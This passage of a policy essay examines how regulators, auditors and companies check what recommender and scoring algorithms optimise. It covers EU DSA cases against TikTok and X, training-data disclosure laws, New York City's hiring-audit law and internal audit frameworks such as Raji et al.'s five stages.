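Early enforcement results concern a simpler right, access to data that are already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that researchers' access at TikTok and other platforms did not really work (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, "EU Commission considers TikTok feed harmful"). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses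 para cumprir exigências da UE*, "Platform X has six months to meet EU demands"). If access to public posts takes this long to settle, a company could replace its model before a dispute over access to the weights is resolved.

### What the Commission has punished

The Commission issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, against X in December 2025. The case concerned misleading blue ticks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not how X ranks posts. A year later, fines on two Chinese-owned marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu, had brought the total to €870 million, according to Scott (2026), *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. AliExpress was fined €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

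The European Commission has come closest to judging an objective function in its case against TikTok, where it issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The February findings covered addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists signs of compulsive use that TikTok disregarded when assessing its risks, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok told Gizmodo that these findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The July findings concerned the protection of minors.

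The November findings are about the recommender itself. The Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed can lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. It also found TikTok's countermeasures ineffective. The feed treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest, even when the viewer is struggling with the subject. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time", as the Commission put it (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). This finding concerns the relative weight of viewing time and "not interested" presses, but it includes no numbers.

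In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even if every video obeys the rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category "Medium-High" before countermeasures and "Medium" after them. Isola found little in the assessment on how often similar videos followed a first viewing, or whether they became more extreme.

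TikTok also supported the lower rating with the wrong kind of evidence. It cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its main countermeasure, which it calls dispersion, instead spaces out videos that are acceptable individually but may cause harm in bulk. If someone saw 12 dieting videos among 40 without dispersion and 11 with it, and none broke a rule, you couldn't tell from the removal figures that dispersion had barely worked. An auditor would need to compare the length of runs of similar videos with dispersion on and off.

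The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. An official quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the finding about the "not interested" button, since investigators can press it, keep watching and see what TikTok shows them next. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

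Checking the proposed remedy would be harder from outside. The Commission suggests, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. In the leaked formula, that would mean setting the weight on predicted playtime to zero. But TikTok could do that and still promote videos that people finish or replay, which are signals that rise and fall with viewing time. The feed might look almost the same to an outsider, but an inspector with the code would see which signals had replaced viewing time.

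TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for a decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act that, as Martin describes it, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" weakens this rule, because a platform could add a survey answer to its value model with a weight close to zero and argue that it had complied.

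### What the law requires about training data

The DSA imposes no general duty to publish where training data came from. Two other laws require summaries of training data, but mainly for the models behind chatbots and image generators. Neither would usually apply to a city that scores welfare claimants or a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. In it, providers name large public datasets, list the most important websites they scraped, and say whether they used licensed material, their own users' data or text generated by other models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

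California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their training datasets, roughly how much data the datasets contain, when they collected the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned or modified it.

Both laws require companies to disclose more than they tend to volunteer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described the model's training data as publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated. This shows that people's judgements went into the model, but not which people made them or what instructions they followed.

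Even a good summary under AB 2013 could leave that gap. The law requires developers to disclose what types of label a dataset contains, but not who applied them or how disagreements were settled. It also covers cleaning, but a developer could answer "we removed low-quality text" without explaining how its filter measured quality. That answer would not reveal that a filter like GPT-3's favours writing from richer areas. The selection rule is the part of a provenance record that these summaries are most likely to omit.

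### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, specifies exactly what an audit must calculate. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and post a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, although a low one may create legal problems under other discrimination laws.

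The ratio contains no information about what the tool predicts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 people in each group would do the job well. One tool predicts job performance, and another ranks longer CVs higher, although CV length is unrelated to performance.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Good workers among the 36 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that predicts performance | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 30 |
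| Tool that prefers long CVs | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 11 |

Both tools get the same result under the law. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the label each was trained on and some independent measure of performance. The law also requires employers to tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics a tool will assess, but "communication skills" could mean a manager's rating, an interviewer's impression or the number of long words in a video interview.

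For tools that give scores, the calculation can also miss differences among the top scorers, because it compares only the share of each group scoring above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the employer may interview only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them could be men.

Lucas Wright and colleagues searched several hundred employers' websites for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits on only a small fraction. They couldn't count the violations, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. A public register of tools, including those their owners consider exempt, would at least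 distinguish these cases.

### Publishing weights and team metrics

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, asks for disclosures much closer to the objective. Platforms would publish the input data and weights their recommenders use, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the recommenders. The group included Narayanan, Thorburn and Stray, whose accounts of how ranking works appear above.

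Team metrics are the boldest item because they concern incentives that code would not reveal. If a platform says it ranks for satisfaction but promotes engineers for raising viewing time, the two published lists would show the conflict. To learn how the company resolves it, an auditor would also need the conditions for launching changes, such as Facebook's refusal to accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

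Companies commonly object to such disclosure by citing trade secrecy, security and privacy, and the strength of each objection depends on the item. The trade secrecy objection is most persuasive for data sources, since a rival could copy an unusual input that predicts behaviour well. In December 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets about its datasets. Ranking weights are less useful to a rival, which would still lack the models and user data that produce the predictions. X published its working weights voluntarily, so at least one company considers the risk acceptable.

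As with X's code, security is a better reason for withholding spam thresholds than for withholding weights. Privacy is a good reason not to publish logs of what individuals watched, but it hardly applies to the metrics used to review a team's performance. If a platform personalises its weights, it could publish averages and ranges. A company can also disclose confidential documents to a regulator without showing them to the public or its competitors.

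The expert group also wants users to have a choice of recommenders, including at least one designed for long-term value. Australia's government proposed user-choice rules for social media algorithms in 2026 (iTnews, *Fed gov targets social media algorithms*). But users can choose between feeds without being told what each one maximises.

Finally, Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent party audit them. Comparing this group with everyone else would reveal delayed effects like those of Facebook's extra notifications.

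A TikTok case shows why such experiments need limits. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. But a law requiring year-long control groups for every change would make platforms deny some users protections that they had reason to think would work. The law could exempt safety changes, provided that someone other than the platform decided which changes qualified.

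## Why do organisations struggle to examine their own objectives?

Every disclosure duty relies on someone at the company being able to state what a system is for, find the data behind it and name whoever chose the target. Research from inside companies suggests that often no one can, even when the company isn't hiding anything.

### A target that moved four times

Managers seldom hand data scientists a finished target variable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one took shape at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. They changed all the names. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. The target then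 went through five versions:

1. **Lead quality.** Some staff thought this depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer stocked the car that the person wanted. They agreed only that a good lead brought the dealer business.
2. **The chance of getting a loan.** The business team settled on this as the meaning of "quality".
3. **The chance of getting a loan from a particular dealer.** Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
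4. **Credit score.** Dealers cared about credit scores, and CarCorp had approximate ones for about 10% of its leads. The team hoped to predict the rest.
5. **A credit score above 500.** CarCorp's suppliers grouped scores into ranges that overlapped and couldn't be combined. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team reduced the target to a yes or no.

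The fifth version failed too. Many records gave the score only as a range, 476–525, which included the cutoff, and the model did barely better than chance on them. Free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether the data would be useful before buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each change was reasonable, but together they altered who stood to benefit. Under the third version, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had lent to similar people. Under the fifth, CarCorp would have ruled that person out. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the third version was fairer, because it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. They argue that the staff never explicitly debated which version was fairer, and instead went with what the available data and the cost of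 getting more allowed.

Error also accumulates along a chain of proxies. Suppose, using invented figures, that lead quality correlates at 0.8 with the chance of a loan, which correlates at 0.8 with dealers' decisions, which correlate at 0.8 with credit scores. If the errors at each link are independent, credit scores correlate with lead quality at only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

By the end, CarCorp's business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and no longer on the difficulty of defining a good lead. An auditor who interviewed him then might have heard only about the fifth version of the target. To learn about the other four, the auditor would need dated notes recording each target and why the team dropped it.

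This was one project, and it never launched, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company. Guerdan explains why such dynamics may be common. A researcher who wants to measure mathematical ability can define it, write a test and then collect the scores, but data scientists usually have to start from data already collected for another purpose.

### Data that nobody can trace

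Even if an auditor knows the target, the company may not know which data its systems use to predict it. Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data* describes a 2021 memo, obtained by Motherboard, by privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. They wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data" and therefore couldn't confidently promise regulators that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose.

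A phone number that someone provides to secure an account can spread through a company's systems. One program might use it to find the person's acquaintances, another might store how many there are, and a third might use that count to predict which advertisements the person will click on. Deleting the phone number would leave the count and the prediction in place. Facebook used security phone numbers for friend suggestions and advertising, and stopped after Gizmodo and academic researchers found out.

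Facebook replied that the memo did not describe its "extensive processes and controls" and did not show that it was breaking privacy law. The memo's writers were asking for changes to Facebook's systems, so they had a reason to describe the problem starkly. But two employees whom the company chose to put forward conceded the memo's central point, telling Motherboard that Facebook lacked technical control over every piece of data. They said that a flag travelled with any data that users had withdrawn from advertising. Such a flag works only if every program that copies the data also copies the flag. If each copying step preserves 99% of the flags (an invented figure), about 61% survive 50 steps.

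In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who try to make their employers' AI systems fair, safe and explainable. They report that developers who start from a pre-trained model made elsewhere know less about the data behind it and have less control over that data. Developers also struggle to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly. A company could therefore lose track of its data even if its own records were complete at the start.

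### Why a team seldom questions its own metric

Someone must have the job of asking whether a target is right. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). The interviewees' work included responsible AI, the industry's name for such efforts. Fourteen worked on it alone, and eleven volunteered on top of their official jobs. One said colleagues responded to the subject by asking, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. The organisations mostly acted under outside pressure, so some staff got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

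Responsibility is clearer now. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that many practitioners have formal instructions to consider these issues, and Deng and colleagues found more specialist posts and more routine testing for unfairness. But more than 120 of their 161 studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who may overrate the importance of their own work. Product managers, who are responsible for launching products, describe the same incentives. One is quoted in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) as saying that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

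A team paid to raise a metric rarely questions it. In an invented example, a video team will get a bonus if viewing time rises by 5%, and its dashboard shows a rise of 6%. An engineer suspects that part of the rise comes from videos playing automatically in empty rooms, but checking would take a month. If the engineer is right, the real rise might be 4%, and the team would lose its bonus. If the engineer is wrong, the team would have spent a month confirming a number that nobody else doubted. The team therefore has good reason not to check, even though the company would benefit from knowing the answer.

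The team's ordinary tests won't reveal the fault either, because they measure success in viewing time. A change that makes more videos play in empty rooms will look like an improvement. A company has the same problem when it checks a model against held-back data that uses the same faulty label as the training data.

A company could let another team decide how to define and check the metric, or reward people for finding faults in it. Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving staff at several levels the power to veto a product. There is some evidence that rewards can change behaviour. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some practitioners kept up good documentation, despite the labour involved, because it counted towards their performance targets.

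### Systems bought from a supplier

When an organisation buys a system, the supplier knows what the system predicts and the buyer knows what happens to the people it scores. A full audit of the label needs both. The buyer can say what it wants to know, measure that independently, and compare the results for people who received the same score. Only the supplier can state the exact target in the training data and retrain the model on a better one.

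In the 2019 care-management study, the hospital's own records were enough to expose the faulty label, but changing the product required the manufacturer's cooperation. Many buyers have less evidence than the hospital did. For example, an employer that screens applicants with purchased software has no performance ratings for the people it rejected.

When knowledge is divided between supplier and client, each can also blame the other. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in or around algorithm auditing for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), and 86% said that the supplier and the client should both be responsible for bias in a bought-in tool. The researchers found that, in practice, suppliers tend to blame clients for misusing the tool, and clients tend to blame suppliers for a flawed model.

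Buyers have the most influence before they sign. Deng and colleagues report that leading firms now include responsible-AI criteria in their purchasing. For a contract to help a buyer audit an objective, it would have to name the target variable and the period the training data covers, let the buyer test the system and publish the results, and require notice whenever the supplier changes the target. A supplier that built its product on someone else's model may be unable to provide some of this information.

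### Cost, speed and the risk of knowing

Companies have understandable reasons not to examine their algorithms too closely. Auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Start-ups in particular told researchers that they could do little to check their models while trying to survive. Delaying a good product can also hurt customers. Spending six months on an audit would be wasteful for a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, but not for a tool that helps decide whether to remove a child from a family.

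Lawyers can also object to audits. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said that many companies' lawyers think they have some protection if they don't know how much their models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, had seen lawyers block internal audits for the sake of "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". The former Facebook employee who reviewed the data memo for Motherboard similarly said that a company gains some legal cover if it can plausibly say it doesn't know what data it has.

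Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault, which would cost $1 million to fix. If the fault stays, there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit. Losing it would cost $5 million if documents show that the company knew, and $2 million if they don't. An audit costs $100,000 and always finds the fault. (All of these figures are invented, and the company loses every lawsuit.)

| Choice | Expected cost to the company |
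|---|---|
| Don't audit | 20% × 10% × $2 million = $40,000 |
| Audit and ignore any fault | $100,000 + 20% × 10% × $5 million = $200,000 |
| Audit and fix any fault | $100,000 + 20% × $1 million = $300,000 |

Not auditing is the cheapest choice, partly because the table leaves out the harm to everyone else. Auditing and fixing the system becomes the cheapest only if the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 75%. That threshold would fall to 30% if courts penalised organisations equally whether or not they knew about the problem. A legal duty to audit, with a large enough fine for failing to, would also change the ranking of these choices.

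Companies are right that written findings can be used against them. Facebook's own data scientists documented the problems with the angry reaction, and their findings became front-page news. But staff can also use the law to argue for an audit. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often win support by presenting an audit as a condition of operating in a regulated market.

### Auditors who depend on the company

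Internal auditors can usually see everything they need but publish less than outsiders, who often lack access. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but no internal auditors did. Half of the independent auditors always disclosed their results, while internal auditors and contractors were more likely to say that they couldn't. The groups were small (12 internal auditors, 16 contractors and 11 independents), so the percentages are rough.

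Access does not give auditors the power to make companies change. Of the auditors surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said that companies would not commit to fixing the problems an audit found. About half did not examine the corporate environment and engineering process behind a system, although this is where they would learn how its target was chosen.

When a company pays for an audit, the auditor can find it harder to be critical, and the company can more easily suppress the report. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites cases in other industries where companies compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and could use non-disclosure agreements to hide the findings. Audits of two suppliers of software for screening job applicants raised similar concerns. HireVue hired an outside firm to audit its product, and critics accused HireVue of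 misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Its competitor pymetrics let contractors examine its code and published the methods and results. But pymetrics had paid for the study, some of its employees were co-authors, and many researchers signed an open letter objecting to its description of the work as a "third-party audit".

Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA* ("Auditing AI"), reports that *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), a book by eleven researchers, defines an audit as a rigorous, systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. This definition allows auditors to test a company against the law or public expectations even if it has never stated a goal, though they usually have to do so without its help. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, one of the book's authors contrasts AI audits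 with audits in which companies must hand over their data, and hopes that regulators will require the same cooperation for AI.

Audits by outsiders who lack access to a company's systems can be slow. Guillaud retells the book's example of Facebook's advertising system. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the system let advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook repeatedly said that it had fixed the problem, but journalists and researchers kept finding new evidence of discrimination. It did not settle with the US Justice Department until 2022, for about $115,000, when it agreed to remove the feature at fault and accept regular independent audits. Guillaud concludes, more gloomily than the book, that audits are hard, slow and cost companies little, though nobody has found anything better.

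### A five-stage internal audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, propose a procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies can use to audit their own products before launch. CarCorp did not use the procedure, but its project is a good test of where each stage would help and where it would run into problems.

In the scoping stage, auditors review the product's purpose, confirm the principles it should follow, and assess who might be harmed. CarCorp's auditors would have started with a request to "improve lead quality", a goal the team had not yet defined. They would have had to repeat this stage each time the target changed.

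Mapping deals with divided responsibility. Auditors record who contributed to the product, interview the engineers, and start a list of ways it could fail. They also ask what the chosen metrics leave out. At CarCorp, auditors could have learned from interviews that the cutoff of 500 was based partly on word of mouth. They might learn less if interviewees would lose a bonus for criticising the metric.

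In the next stage, artifact collection, auditors gather datasheets and other records, and may require the product team to write any that are missing. At CarCorp, auditors would have discovered that the company had credit scores for only a tenth of its leads. But a datasheet written afterwards can't recover facts that nobody recorded, and if the organisation bought the system, the supplier may hold the documents.

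In the testing stage, auditors try to make the system fail and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. An obvious test of CarCorp's final target would have been to count how many people with scores below 500 had received loans from dealers. That required approval data, and the team had turned to credit scores because it lacked that data. Auditors also need to choose tests before seeing the results. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

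Finally, in the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file the evidence in a "design history file", borrowed from makers of medical devices. They may advise the company to abandon the product, but managers still decide whether to launch it. The legal objection matters most at this stage, because the file is a dated record of known faults.

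Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and see such audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so a team that releases a new version every fortnight may struggle to fit it in. They allow a lighter version for less risky products, but leave open how a company should decide which systems to audit. A company could therefore complete all five stages for a minor product, such as a photo booth, and never examine its main ranking system.

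### Is there evidence that it works?

Raji and colleagues call their procedure "validated", but they demonstrate it only on two invented clients, one with the photo booth and one with a tool for detecting child abuse. They also draw on other industries, such as commercial aviation, which relies heavily on documented checks and has about one accident per two million flights. But that record also depends on regulators, manufacturers and decades of crash investigations, so it can't show how much an internal audit would achieve alone.

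Later research has focused more on whether companies adopt such methods than on whether the methods work. Deng and colleagues report that datasheets and fairness tests are more widely used, and describe recent studies in which teams considered bias while still formulating the problem. But many tools still deal mainly with a model's outputs rather than the choice of target, and practitioners worry that documentation will become box-ticking. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

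Internal reviews can stop a bad product, as when Amazon abandoned its hiring algorithm after a review found that it discriminated against women. That was before Raji and colleagues published their framework, and one widely reported success doesn't show how many reviews changed nothing.

A large company could run a much better test by auditing a random half of its new projects and comparing them with the rest. If 10% of teams normally change their target before launch and audits raise this to 30% (again, invented figures), about 60 projects in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would also have to follow the products after launch, because a team might change its target just to satisfy the auditors. Someone outside the company should judge whether each new target was better than the old one, since the teams would have an interest in saying it was.
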